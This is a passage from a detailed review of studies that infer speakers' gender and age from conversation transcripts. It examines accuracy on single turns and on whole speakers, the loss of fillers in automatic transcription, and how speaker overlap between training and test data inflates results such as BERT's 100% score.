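- how much it resembles one between two women;
- a score for the speaker from a classifier trained only on people talking to women, or only on people talking to men, depending on the partner's most likely gender;
- the ordinary classifier's score for the speaker.

Accuracy rose from 90.8% to 91.3% on Fisher (about nine more correct sides out of 2,008) and from 90.2% to 91.6% on Switchboard (about eleven more out of 808). Adding a few turn-taking features raised it to 91.7% on Fisher and 92.2% on Switchboard. On Fisher, the total improvement was still only a small part of what perfect knowledge of the pairing would have brought.

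### Several conversations from one person

The predictions on Fisher and Switchboard so far each used a single call. Garera and Yarowsky also predicted each speaker's gender by majority vote across all of that person's calls. Fisher speakers averaged about two calls each, too few for the vote to correct a mistake, and accuracy from words alone stayed at 90.5%.

Switchboard speakers averaged more than nine calls each. Voting across each speaker's calls identified gender with 92.8% accuracy from words alone and 96.9% with the partner model and turn-taking features. These percentages match 90 and 94 correct answers out of 97 speakers, a difference of four people. A result of 94 out of 97 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 91% and 99%.

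Voting helped less than one might expect. If errors were random, a program that was right in 90% of calls would label 99.9% of speakers correctly by majority vote over nine calls. The actual figure was 92.8%, which suggests that the program repeatedly mislabelled the same few people. If a woman talks like most of the men in the training data, more of her speech strengthens the wrong guess instead of correcting it.

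### Why did the British study reach only 71%?

Liesenfeld and colleagues predicted gender from everything a person said in the Spoken BNC2014. Using words alone, they were right 71% of the time. The standard error was 5.4 percentage points, so chance variation is unlikely to explain the gap between 71% and 92%. Adding non-lexical features raised accuracy to 81%, and BERT scored a suspicious 100%.

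| Study | Training speakers | Talk behind each guess | Common words | Baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulis and Ostendorf, Fisher | 8,899 | One call, median 954 words | Kept | 58% | 92.5% |
| Garera and Yarowsky, Switchboard | 443 | One call | Kept | 52% | 90.2% |
| Liesenfeld and colleagues, Spoken BNC2014 | 549 at most | All of a person's talk, about 16,000 words on average | Removed | 50% | 71% |

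The amount of talk cannot be the reason, because the British speakers supplied far more of it. The small number of speakers may have contributed, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Liesenfeld and colleagues had 305 speakers of each gender, and a program that learns from a few hundred people will give too much weight to words that only a handful of them used. Yet Garera and Yarowsky reached 90.2% after training on 443 Switchboard speakers. The comparison is imperfect, because those speakers supplied 4,062 training examples, roughly nine each, whereas each British speaker's talk was pooled into one example.

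Removing stopwords probably matters too. Six of the twenty strongest cues for women in Garera and Yarowsky's Fisher classifier consist entirely of words on standard stopword lists: "have", "so", "because", "and", "but" and "I have".

The kind of talk also differs. Strangers on the telephone introduce themselves and explain their circumstances. A woman talking at home with people who know her husband has little reason to say "my husband" and will more often use his name. The British speakers also chose their own subjects, which could have helped the classifier by letting men's and women's interests show, or hurt it by filling the data with words from particular occasions.

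Other differences would tend to lower accuracy in the British data. Transcribers often confused the voices in larger groups. Liesenfeld and colleagues also did not control for who was talking to whom, and gender is harder to detect in mixed company. Mixed company cannot fully explain the lower accuracy, though, since accuracy in mixed-gender Fisher calls was still 84%.

These are only possible explanations, because no study has changed one factor at a time. A study could, for example, run the same classifier on the British transcripts with and without stopwords, or on a few hundred Fisher callers with each caller's transcripts combined into one.

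### Other languages and later work

The telephone results hold in at least one other language. Garera and Yarowsky trained their system on 499 conversations in Gulf Arabic and tested it on 200 more, with no speaker in both sets. It reached 92% accuracy from words and short phrases, against a baseline of 52.5%, and the partner model raised this to 95%. The larger gain may be because Arabic has different words for "you" when addressing a man and a woman, so the partner's words can reveal the speaker's gender.

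In some languages, speakers reveal their own gender through grammar. Miok, Hidalgo-Tenorio and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-aspect Multilingual and Cross-lingual Parliamentary Speech Analysis*, studied transcripts from six national parliaments. A Czech politician saying "I would say" uses *řekl* if he is a man and *řekla* if she is a woman. Slovene marks the difference in "I said", and Spanish in "I'm sick of". English does not mark it in any of these phrases. When Miok and colleagues translated the speeches into English, which removes most of this marking, classifiers could still detect gender, but much less well for Czech and Slovene. High accuracy in such languages may therefore come more from verb endings than from style. Parliamentary speeches are more prepared than conversation, so the size of the effect may differ in everyday talk.

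Recent research on transcripts has moved towards larger collections and newer models. *사회언어학 연구를 위한 한국어 미세조정 언어모델* ("Fine-tuned Korean language models for sociolinguistic research"; Noh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained three models to detect gender, age and dialect in transcripts of 4,000 hours of speech by middle-aged and elderly Koreans. The model with the largest vocabulary did best on all three tasks. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose language models can judge better than chance whether two speakers in English podcasts have the same sex label, though software inferred most of those labels from the speakers' voices.

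Most accuracies reported in this field come from classifiers tested on the same kind of material they were trained on. Garera and Yarowsky, for example, trained separate classifiers for Fisher, Switchboard and Arabic. Research on written text suggests that accuracy would drop on a new collection. In *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024) trained classifiers on English blogs and on online chats, with equal numbers of women and men. Their best model was right about 79% of blog authors after training on blogs, but 69% after training on chats. For chat authors, its accuracy fell from 64% after training on chats to 55% after training on blogs. The accuracy of logistic regression, the method Liesenfeld and colleagues used, fell further on the blogs, from 76% to 57%. Chen and colleagues also found that errors were common on topics that one gender wrote about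 more than the other. The classifiers were more likely to label a man "female", for example, if he wrote about a subject popular with women.

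## What do fillers and turn-taking add to the words?

Two studies trained a classifier on words and then gave it information about fillers, laughter and turn-taking. Liesenfeld and colleagues added everything in one step, while Garera and Yarowsky started from their partner model and added features a few at a time. The last column below shows the share of remaining errors that the additions removed.

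| Test | Label | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liesenfeld and colleagues, whole speaker | Gender | 71.0% | 80.7% | 34% |
| Liesenfeld and colleagues, whole speaker | Age | 89.5% | 92.0% | 24% |
| Liesenfeld and colleagues, single turn | Gender | 62.4% | 63.6% | 3% |
| Liesenfeld and colleagues, single turn | Age | 67.3% | 67.7% | 1% |
| Garera and Yarowsky, one Fisher call | Gender | 91.28% | 91.68% | 5% |
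| Garera and Yarowsky, one Switchboard call | Gender | 91.58% | 92.20% | 7% |
| Garera and Yarowsky, one Fisher call | Age | 82.77% | 84.03% | 7% |

Only the first row shows a large gain in accuracy. The 2.5-point gain for age in the second row amounts to two or three more people classified correctly, because that test had only about 100 speakers.

The American gains are also small when converted into conversation sides. For gender, the full set of features added eight correct sides out of 2,008 on Fisher and five out of 808 on Switchboard. On Fisher, four features added one correct side each: the share of "yeah", laughter, the share of utterances with three words or fewer, and auxiliary verbs. Subordinate clauses and sounds such as "mhm" together added two, the speaker's share of all utterances added one, and passive verbs added one. Several of these features describe grammar, and only the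 share of short utterances and the speaker's share of all utterances clearly concern turn-taking.

Even these few sides may be partly due to luck. Garera and Yarowsky chose their features by checking how accuracy changed as they added or removed them, and they don't mention using a separate group of speakers for this. If they used the test calls, they would have tended to keep features that happened to help on those calls.

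The extra features helped the age classifier label about 25 more conversation sides correctly. The largest gains, about eight sides each, came from the share of "yeah" and from combining the type-token ratio with lip smacks. In Garera and Yarowsky's majority vote over each person's Switchboard calls, the extra features account for three of the 94 correct gender labels. In the Fisher vote, they raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

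### Why was the British gain so much larger?

The two studies probably differ most in what they counted as a word. The American classifiers already counted "uh", "um", "mhm" and the transcribers' laughter marks as words. On Fisher, laughter was the fourth strongest cue that a speaker was a woman, and "uh" was the third strongest cue that a speaker was a man. A feature such as the share of "mm"-like sounds mostly repeats information already in the word counts. Speaking rate, the time between a person's utterances and their share of the conversation were new information, but they added little.

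Liesenfeld and colleagues imply that their first classifier received no fillers or backchannels. Their second received these and the turn-taking features together, so there is no separate figure for turn-taking. Most of the ten-point gain could come from the fillers and backchannels.

The British classifier also had more room to improve. It made 29 errors per 100 speakers before the additions, compared with about 9 per 100 conversation sides in the American tests.

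### Could the ten-point gain be chance?

Liesenfeld and colleagues report a "standard error" of 5.4 points for gender accuracy from words alone and 5.6 points with all the other features added. They don't explain how they calculated these figures.

If the figures are the standard errors of the averages, the standard error of the difference is √(5.4² + 5.6²) = 7.8 points. The gain of 9.8 points is then only 1.25 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. If the figures instead show how much accuracy varied among the ten parts of the cross-validation, the standard error of each average is smaller by a factor of √10. The gain is then about four standard errors, which would rarely occur by chance.

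The size of the figures does not show which reading is right. With 610 speakers split into ten parts of 61, chance alone would make accuracy vary by about 5.8 points from part to part, which fits the second reading. For age, accuracy should vary by about 10 points between parts of about ten speakers, but the reported figure is 3.5, which fits the first reading.

Both calculations also treat the two classifiers as if they had labelled different people, although they labelled the same ones. A paired comparison would account for this. The usual method, McNemar's test, uses only the speakers whom one classifier got right and the other got wrong. It tests whether the second classifier got significantly more of these speakers right than the first did.

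If the percentages cover all 610 speakers, the number of correct labels rose from about 433 to 492. Chance would produce a gain this large less than once in 1,000 tries, even in the least favourable case, where the second classifier corrected all 177 earlier errors and made 118 new ones. If the percentages cover only one part of the data, with 61 speakers, the gain is about six people and could easily be luck.

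Publishing both predictions for each speaker would answer this question. To find out what caused the gain, researchers would also need to add the features in stages, with fillers and backchannels first, then laughter, then pauses and overlaps. Repeating this with many different splits of the speakers would show whether the result depends on who was in the training data.

### Turn-taking without the words

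Neither study tested turn-taking features alone, but other research on the timing of turns suggests that they would be weak evidence of gender or age. *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking* (Cavalcanti and Skantze, 2025) measured the gap between one speaker stopping and the other starting in 10,950 Fisher calls, counting overlaps as negative gaps. The average gap was 0.30 seconds. Men took slightly longer to start than women, and older people started slightly sooner than younger ones.

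Sex explained 3.2% of the variation in speakers' average gaps, and age 1.3%. If the averages follow a bell curve for each sex, 3.2% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.37. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, the best cut-off would then identify gender correctly about 57% of the time, compared with more than 90% from the words of a Fisher call.

The conversation partner mattered far more than sex or age. Because many people took part in several calls, Cavalcanti and Skantze could separate the influence of the individual from that of the pair. The pair accounted for 41.5% of the variation, the individual speaker for 12.8%, and sex and age for less than 1% each. Two strangers on the same call had more similar gaps than one person had on two different calls, so a speaker's timing partly reflects the other person.

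The pattern is different on television. *Modeling turn-taking with distant viewing* (2026) reports a median gap of 470 milliseconds when one woman followed another and 459 when one man followed another. The median was 505 when a man followed a woman and 550 when a woman followed a man. These figures are almost no help in telling two women from two men, and editing can change the gaps.

Timing may distinguish individuals better than it distinguishes genders or age groups. Laskowski and Schultz (2008), in *Recovering Participant Identities in Meetings from a Probabilistic Description of Vocal Interaction*, argued that the times at which people start and stop talking in meetings depend strongly on who they are. A person's timing can be recognisable without being typical of their gender or age group.

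Typed conversations show a similar contrast between timing and words. In *Look Who's Talking*, Welch, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2019) studied nearly half a million messages between one of the researchers and 104 other people. They tried to guess whether each person was the same gender as the researcher, and whether they were younger, older or about the same age. They always tested on someone whose messages were not used in training.

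The program identified gender correctly for 90 of the 104 people (86.5%) using only their words. Adding the time between messages, the hour, the day and the season reduced this to 89. Using all the additional features, including message frequency and who mentioned whom, reduced it to 79. For relative age, adding timing lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 44.2%, the same as always guessing "same age".

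Timing did raise accuracy in identifying the researcher's co-workers, from 80.8% to 85.6%, perhaps because colleagues tend to write during working hours. Every conversation involved the same researcher, so these results may not apply to other people's chats.

### What automatic transcription leaves out

The American and British studies used transcripts made by people. Today speech recognisers, programs that turn audio into text, often make the transcripts, and most leave out fillers. The table shows, for several systems tested in 2026, the share of fillers in a reference transcript that each system wrote down.

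| Recogniser | Speech | Fillers written down |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | English learners in three regions | 0.4–4.2% |
| Whisper | English learners in three regions | 1.6–7.1% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3-Pro | English learners in three regions | 17.6–32.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | English learners in three regions | 82.5–93.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Meetings in English | 6.6% |
| CrisperWhisper 2, verbatim setting | Survey interviews in German | 64–78% |
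| Other systems in the German test | Survey interviews in German | 30% at most |

The first four rows come from *Beyond WER* (Husain, Pandey and Singh, 2026), which tested speakers from India, Indonesia and Latin America. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the reference transcripts, and people checked only a sample. The meeting result comes from *UMAI* (Kim, 2026), and the German results from *InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026).

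A speech recogniser can have a low word error rate, the usual measure of quality, and still lose nearly all of this information. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 9.6% for the Indian speakers but transcribed only 1.6% of their fillers.

Speech recognisers often detect fillers but leave them out of the transcript. Kim examined 559 places in meeting recordings where someone had said "uh" or "um". The filler was among Qwen3-ASR's five most likely choices for the next piece of text at 77% of these places, but the word after it usually ranked higher. Kim used the recogniser's internal values to restore missing fillers, which raised the share of spoken fillers in the final transcript from 6.6% to 74%.

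Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, trace the problem to training data that mixes word-for-word transcripts with tidied ones. They trained versions of Whisper on different mixtures. When 15% to 85% of the examples were word-for-word, the program sometimes wrote hesitations and sometimes dropped them, and users could not control which. Marking each training example with the desired style made the output much more consistent.

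Standard Whisper has no such setting. Users can give it a prompt that contains fillers, but according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), this often makes Whisper add words that nobody said. Retraining works better. In *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* (2026), it raised Whisper's recognition of common fillers and similar short words from 7% to 63%.

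### Pauses, overlaps and speaker labels

A transcript can still show pauses when the speech recogniser has left out fillers such as "um". Recognisers often record when each stretch of text begins and ends, so an omitted filler leaves a gap in the timeline. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) describes a dataset in which only 7% of the Whisper transcripts contained any filler. The paper's method derives 16 timing measures from the gaps, including their number and length.

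But these times are often too imprecise for measuring turn-taking. Wagner and colleagues found that standard Whisper misplaced word boundaries by an average of 568 milliseconds in speech with many hesitations, nearly twice the average gap between Fisher callers. A version they trained to place words in time reduced the average error to 102 milliseconds. The longer pauses that transcribers marked in the Spoken BNC2014, which last one to five seconds, would be easier to recover.

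Transcription systems often miss short responses. In the German interviews, every system missed 13% to 23% of one-word lines, even though each speaker had a separate recording. Systems that first cut the audio into stretches of speech missed at most 1% of lines with ten or more words.

Losing a short turn also joins the turns on either side of it. Suppose two people take 100 turns averaging nine words, and 30 of the turns are single words. If the recogniser misses six of those, six pairs of neighbouring turns merge, and the transcript has 88 turns averaging 10.2 words, 13% more than before. The difference between women's and men's average turn length in the Spoken BNC2014 was only about 5%.

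When several people share one microphone, software must also work out who is speaking, a task called diarization. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) compared commercial services with their own system on office meetings in which about 30% of the speech overlapped. The services from ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI, Deepgram and OpenAI assigned each word or segment to one speaker and did not record when people talked at the same time, so a program could not count overlaps from their output.

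Diarization software can also detect speakers who don't exist. In *Modeling turn-taking with distant viewing*, the software counted the speakers correctly in 44 of 51 artificial two-host podcasts. In the other seven, it detected at least one extra speaker, whom it classified as male because of a low pitch. This kind of error assigns some of a real speaker's turns to the nonexistent one.

Despite these losses, automatic transcripts still reveal a lot about who is talking. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programs could tell if two Fisher transcripts came from the same person. The programs did about as well with transcripts from five speech recognisers, with error rates of 14% to 32%, as with human transcripts. When more than 90% of the words were wrong, the programs relied on the length of each utterance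 instead. Those lengths came largely from people, because the researchers had cut most of the audio at the turn boundaries in the human transcripts.

However, programs trained on human transcripts did not work well on automatic ones. A gender classifier could have the same problem if it learned to treat "uh" as a sign of a male speaker and was then given transcripts from a recogniser that almost never writes "uh".

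## Why does accuracy fall when only one turn is available?

Liesenfeld and colleagues built a classifier that identified gender correctly for 81% of speakers when given everything they had said, but for only 64% of turns when given one turn at a time. For age, accuracy fell from 92% to 68%. The baseline was 50% throughout.

The researchers attribute the fall to the many turns that are very short and contain nothing typical of either group. That is probably right, but it explains only part of the fall.

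### Most turns contain only a few words

Tang (2025), in *Aged to Perfection*, measured the turns in the Spoken BNC2014. They average 8.8 words, but a few long stories pull that figure up. Half of all turns have five words or fewer, a quarter have one or two, and the longest has 960.

Liesenfeld and colleagues shortened them further by removing stopwords. Sam's line from the invented exchange, "She was up at six for it", would keep little more than "six". If a turn has no words left and no laughter, pause or other marked feature, every count in the logistic regression formula is zero. The score then equals the constant, and the guess is no better than chance.

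If the classifier were right only half the time on turns of one or two words, it would need to be right about 68% of the time on the rest to reach 63.6% overall. So even most longer turns reveal little about gender.

Jansen and colleagues looked more closely at which turns are misclassified. They used several programs to classify the speaker of each of 67,282 turns from the same corpus as either aged 19 to 29 or at least 50. The two most accurate were BERT, which was right 72.9% of the time, and a logistic regression using sequences of up to three words, at 72.2%.

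| Result for the turn | Share of turns | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs right | 63.2% | 13.5 words |
| Only BERT right | 9.1% | 11.5 words |
| Only logistic regression right | 7.9% | 10.4 words |
| Both programs wrong | 19.8% | 5.8 words |

The two programs were both wrong on 20% of turns, although they work in very different ways. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 8%. This suggests that the information is often missing from the turn, and that a better program would not find much more.

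A single turn may be only "yeah" or "mm", which people in both age groups say. A program given only the words must label every "yeah" the same way, whoever said it. If 55 of every 100 "yeah" turns came from younger speakers, the best label would be "young", and it would be wrong for the other 45. Both programs treated "yeah" as a sign of youth, so they mislabelled the over-50s who said it, but they disagreed about "really?".

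The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit on accuracy for gender. Men in the Spoken BNC2014 used "mm" and similar sounds at 68% of the women's rate, so if men and women talked equally, women would produce about 60% of these sounds. A program that always answered "female" would be right about that often on turns consisting only of such a sound, and no program could do better from the sound alone.

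A few extra words can be enough to identify a speaker's age group, as when both programs correctly assigned "do you have exams again?" to a younger speaker. Some very short turns also indicate age, since "hmm" was typical of the younger group and "right right" of the older one. Jansen and colleagues therefore advise against discarding turns just because they are short. They suggest giving programs several turns at once, or the whole dialogue, which would also show what a "mm" was responding to.

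Wang, Kathol and Bratt (2011), in *Automatic detection of speaker attributes based on utterance text*, concluded that models using only a speaker's words could identify age, gender, native language and region about as well as systems that also have the audio. They combined several classification methods and added features inspired by dictionaries that sort words by psychological category or emotional tone. Such categories could help with short texts, because a program can learn something from a rare word by grouping it with similar ones. But their conclusion compares text with audio, not short texts with long ones, and word categories can't distinguish two speakers whose only turn is "yeah".

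### How evidence adds up over several turns

One way to combine turns is to measure how strongly each one points towards a group and add up the results. The measure is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a turn *t* is if the speaker is a man with how probable it is if the speaker is a woman:

LLR(*t*) = log( *p*(*t*|male) / *p*(*t*|female) )

A positive value points towards "male", a negative value towards "female", and zero means that the turn is uninformative. For *n* turns, the total is

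*S* = LLR(*t*₁) + LLR(*t*₂) + … + LLR(*t*ₙ)

If women and men are equally common in the data, the probability of "male" is 1 / (1 + e^(−*S*)), the same formula as in logistic regression. Simple addition is correct only if the turns are independent, meaning that once the speaker's gender is known, one turn doesn't help predict the next.

The figures below are invented.

| Turn | Probability of "male" from this turn | LLR |
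|---|---|---|
| "mm" | 40% | −0.41 |
| "oh" | 45% | −0.20 |
| "my wife got them" | 90% | +2.20 |
| All three together | 83% | +1.59 |

The third turn is stronger evidence than the other two combined. A majority vote would still choose "female" by two to one, because it gives each turn equal weight.

The accuracy of majority voting is easy to calculate, which makes it useful for illustration. If each turn is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *n* is odd, the vote is right with probability

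*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*)

The sum covers every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, which are the cases where more than half of the turns are right. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* turns out of *n*. The next table uses *p* = 63.6%, the single-turn accuracy for gender.

| Independent turns | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 9 | 80% |
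| 25 | 92% |
| 101 | 99.8% |

### Why 1,800 turns are worth only about ten

Speakers in the gender sample averaged about 1,800 turns each, but accuracy for whole speakers was only 81%, which is what a vote across about 10 independent turns would achieve. A vote across 1,800 independent turns would almost never be wrong. For age, accuracy for whole speakers was 92%, equivalent to a vote across about 15 independent turns.

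This comparison is only a rough illustration, because Liesenfeld and colleagues trained the two classifiers separately and did not combine single-turn guesses. They trained the single-turn classifier for gender on more than 800,000 turns, but the whole-speaker classifier on at most 549 people. That small number of examples may explain some of the shortfall.

The main reason is probably that some people consistently talk unlike most of their group, which also limited Garera and Yarowsky's vote over Switchboard calls. Suppose the single-turn classifier's accuracy varies by speaker. With enough turns, a majority vote then gets a speaker's gender wrong only if the classifier is wrong on most of that speaker's turns. If accuracy across speakers follows a bell curve with a mean of 63.6%, and 19% of speakers fall below 50%, then the middle two-thirds of speakers fall between about 48% and 79%.

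Statisticians describe the same effect with an effective sample size. If the results for any two turns by the same speaker have a correlation of *r*, then *n* turns are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.1, which is a weak correlation, 1,800 turns are worth 10. A million turns would also be worth 10, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*.

A shared topic makes turns from the same conversation more correlated. Tang found an average of 2.9 speakers in each of the corpus's 1,251 recordings, so its 668 speakers took part in about five recordings each on average. A man who discusses his sister's baby throughout one recording will produce hundreds of turns that resemble the women's talk in the training data. A few turns from each of several conversations should therefore be more informative than the same number from one conversation.

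Gillick (2010), in *Can Conversational Word Usage be Used to Predict Speaker Demographics?*, measured how accuracy grows with the amount of talk. He used automatic transcripts of telephone calls by 538 native speakers of American English. For each trait, his program checked which of 2,000 informative two-word sequences a person had used. He trained it on 400 speakers, tested it on the other 138, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table converts his error rates into accuracies.

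| Average words per speaker | Gender | Four age groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 36% |
| 500 | 73% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 53% |
| 1,500 | 79% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 81% | 63% |
| 2,500 | 82% | 65% |
| Baseline | 61% | 34% |

The first 1,000 words help most in inferring gender. Going from 100 words to 1,000 raised accuracy by 15 points, and another 1,500 words raised it by only 4. We would expect this if a minority of speakers consistently talk unlike others of their gender. But Gillick shortened the training texts as well as the test texts, so the low scores at 100 words partly reflect a poorly trained program. A better-trained program might do better with the same 100 words.

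Accuracy is similarly lower on Twitter when only one message is available. In *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, Burger, Henderson and colleagues (2011) collected tweets from about 184,000 users and kept each user's tweets together in either the training or the test data. Accuracy was 66.5% from one tweet and 74.5% from all of a user's tweets, an average of 22, against a baseline of 54%. If tweets were independent and each was classified with 66.5% accuracy, a majority vote over 21 of them would be right about 94% of the time. Some of the gap between 94% and 74.5% must come from users who had posted only once or twice.

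Combining decisions also helps with recorded voices. Weninger, Marchi and Schuller combined guesses about single utterances over periods of up to several minutes to recognise intoxication, sleepiness, age and gender. This improved average recall (the share of each group identified correctly, averaged across groups) by up to 5 to 11 points, depending on the task.

### Why did BERT do so much better?

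BERT's results in Liesenfeld and colleagues' study hardly seem to follow this pattern. It labelled both gender and age correctly for every speaker when given everything they said, and about 90% of the time when given a single turn. Jansen and colleagues also used BERT on single turns, from the Spoken BNC2014, where it barely beat logistic regression.

| Single-turn test, words only | Logistic regression | BERT | Difference |
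|---|---|---|---|
| Liesenfeld and colleagues, gender | 62.4% | 89.4% | 27.0 points |
| Liesenfeld and colleagues, up to 18 or at least 70 | 67.3% | 90.5% | 23.2 points |
| Jansen and colleagues, 19–29 or at least 50 | 72.2% | 72.9% | 0.7 points |

The two studies used different age groups, and children should be easier to tell from people over 70 than people in their twenties are from people over 50. But logistic regression scored lower in Liesenfeld and colleagues' test despite the wider age gap, perhaps because they had removed the stopwords. They also used a larger version of BERT and about three times as many turns. Those differences might raise accuracy by a few points, but it would be surprising if they raised it from 73% to 91%.

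Short turns make the 89.4% accuracy for gender even harder to explain. If a program can be right at most 60% of the time on the quarter of turns that have one or two words, it must be right on 99% of the others to reach 89.4% overall. Liesenfeld and colleagues may have dropped turns that were empty after cleaning, but their total of around a million turns suggests they dropped few. They also say that BERT's vocabulary lacks sounds such as "mhm", so it had even less information on many short turns.

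### When the program recognises the speaker

Having the same speakers in the training and test data could explain part of the high score. If Liesenfeld and colleagues split the turns at random, a speaker with 1,800 turns would have about 1,620 in the training data and 180 in the test data. For nearly every test turn, the program would already have trained on other labelled turns from the same speaker.

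The program could then predict the label correctly without having learned anything about how women and men talk. Suppose one woman in the corpus often mentions her dog Biscuit. During training, the program learns to associate "Biscuit" with the label "female", so it correctly predicts "female" for "Biscuit's been sick again" in the test. It would wrongly make the same prediction for a man outside the corpus who mentions his own dog Biscuit. A large model such as BERT can learn many more of these associations than logistic regression, including ones based on unusual combinations of common words.

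Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how large the effect can be in a different task, detecting depression from recorded speech. They used interviews with 189 people and set aside 714 segments from 38 of them for testing. They trained one version of their program on 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. They trained a second on the same number of segments, but 714 of those were other recordings of the 38 test speakers.

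Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 97.7% when the training data included segments from the test speakers, even though these made up only one training segment in seven. The program trained with this overlap could also identify the speaker among the 38 people 91% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance.

The same flaw has produced a perfect score in accent recognition. He and Beigi (2026), in *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, used English recordings of 24 people, four for each of six first languages. When recordings of the same people were in both the training and test sets, their program identified the first language with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 81.4% when they tested it only on people who were not in the training set.

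Speaker overlap matters most when the correct answer is the same every time a person speaks, as with gender, age group or accent. A program can then answer correctly by recognising the speaker. In speech recognition, the correct answer is the words spoken, which vary, so recognising the speaker helps much less. *WAXAL* (2026) reports that removing speaker overlap raised the word error rates of three speech recognisers by only 2 to 3 percentage points, averaged over 13 African languages.

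The results for depression and accent come from audio, and a voice identifies a person far more easily than a few words do. In transcripts, the subject of the conversation may reveal more about who is speaking than their style does. Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested whether programs could tell if two stretches of podcast transcript came from the same speaker. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, so chance is 0.5. A program that compares the meaning of texts had a rate of 0.35 overall but 0.46 within a single episode, apparently because it relied more on the episode's subject than on how people spoke. Large language models did better within an episode, at 0.32 to 0.35, so style also helps to identify speakers. Every model they tested on shorter texts did worse with 50 words than with 200,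 which is one reason releasing shorter excerpts offers some protection.

When turns are split at random, turns from the same conversation end up in both the training and test sets, so a model can use the conversation's topic as a clue. This could affect Jansen and colleagues' results, since they also split their turns at random. They used only conversations between people in the same age group, so a topic word such as "shed" can point to the right age for both speakers. Accuracy on new speakers may therefore be lower than their 73%.

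Overlap was likely in both studies, so it does not by itself explain why BERT scored so much higher in one of them. Overlap also cannot help a model classify a turn such as "yeah", which does not identify the speaker.

The 64% from logistic regression may also be inflated. Gillick kept his speakers separate, and with 100 words his program was only 2 points above the baseline for gender. Liesenfeld and colleagues' classifier was nearly 14 points above the baseline with an average of 9 words. It had far more training data, which could explain much of the difference, but the true fall in accuracy from whole speakers to single turns could be larger than they reported.

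### The 100% score for whole speakers

The perfect score is unlikely to be luck. Boulis and Ostendorf reached 92.5% accuracy on Fisher. If the test set was one-tenth of the 610 speakers, a program with that true accuracy would label all 61 correctly less than once in 100 tries.

Speakers should not overlap between the training and test sets if each person's talk forms a single example. But BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the average speaker in the gender sample produced about 16,000 words. Liesenfeld and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this limit.

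BERT may have processed only the beginning of each person's talk. If so, it would have labelled everyone correctly from about 3% of what the average person said. Gillick's program was right 73% of the time with 500 words, so a perfect score from so little text would be extraordinary, even for a much better model.

Alternatively, they may have cut each person's talk into pieces of up to 512 tokens. An average speaker would fill more than 30 pieces, and a random split would put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The same speakers would then appear in both sets, as they did in He and Beigi's 100% result. A third possibility is that they combined BERT's guesses about single turns. If BERT had trained on most of each person's turns, the combined guess would also depend on speaker overlap.

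The published description does not settle which of these happened, or whether something else went wrong. The 100% needs a rerun with separate speakers.

### How to test single turns properly

A sound test would share no speakers or conversations with the training data. If only the speakers were separated, a test speaker's conversation partner could still be in the training data, and the program could learn to link the subject they discussed with one label.

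When Garera and Yarowsky trained programs to classify whole conversations, they removed from the training data every conversation that involved a test speaker or a test speaker's partner. This was fairly easy with telephone calls between strangers. In the Spoken BNC2014, relatives and friends appear together in several recordings, so researchers would have to find groups of people linked by shared recordings and put each whole group in either the training data or the test data. If one group turned out to be very large, they could leave out the few recordings that connect its parts.

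Researchers could check for leakage by giving each speaker a random label and training the program again. Random labels are unrelated to how people talk, so accuracy should be about 50% if there is no leakage. A clearly higher score would mean the program was recognising speakers or conversations. Yeh and colleagues' method, which compares two training sets of equal size, one with the test speakers and one without, would then show how much this affects accuracy on the real labels.

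Researchers should also report accuracy by turn length. Based on Tang's figures, four bands of roughly equal size would be one or two words, three to five, six to eleven, and twelve or more. Each band should have its own baseline, because the balance of women and men or of age groups may differ between short and long turns. A single average hides these differences and also depends on how many "mm" turns the transcriber wrote down.

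The margin of error should reflect the number of speakers as well as the number of turns. Liesenfeld and colleagues give a standard error of 0.13 points for their single-turn gender result. That is close to the 0.16 points expected if their roughly 96,000 test turns were independent, but those turns came from no more than 670 people. If results for the same person's turns had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.6 points. For age, with only 105 speakers, it would be larger. Researchers can estimate the standard error by repeatedly drawing random samples of speakers, including all of each speaker's turns, and measuring how much the accuracy varies.

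## How well can age be inferred, and what do small samples allow one to claim?

Liesenfeld and colleagues' logistic regression distinguished speakers aged 70 or over from those aged 18 or under with 92% accuracy, using everything a person said. It reached 81% for gender, so age looks easier to infer. But the age result comes from only about 50 people in each group, and the researchers call this set "almost unsuitable for a classification task".

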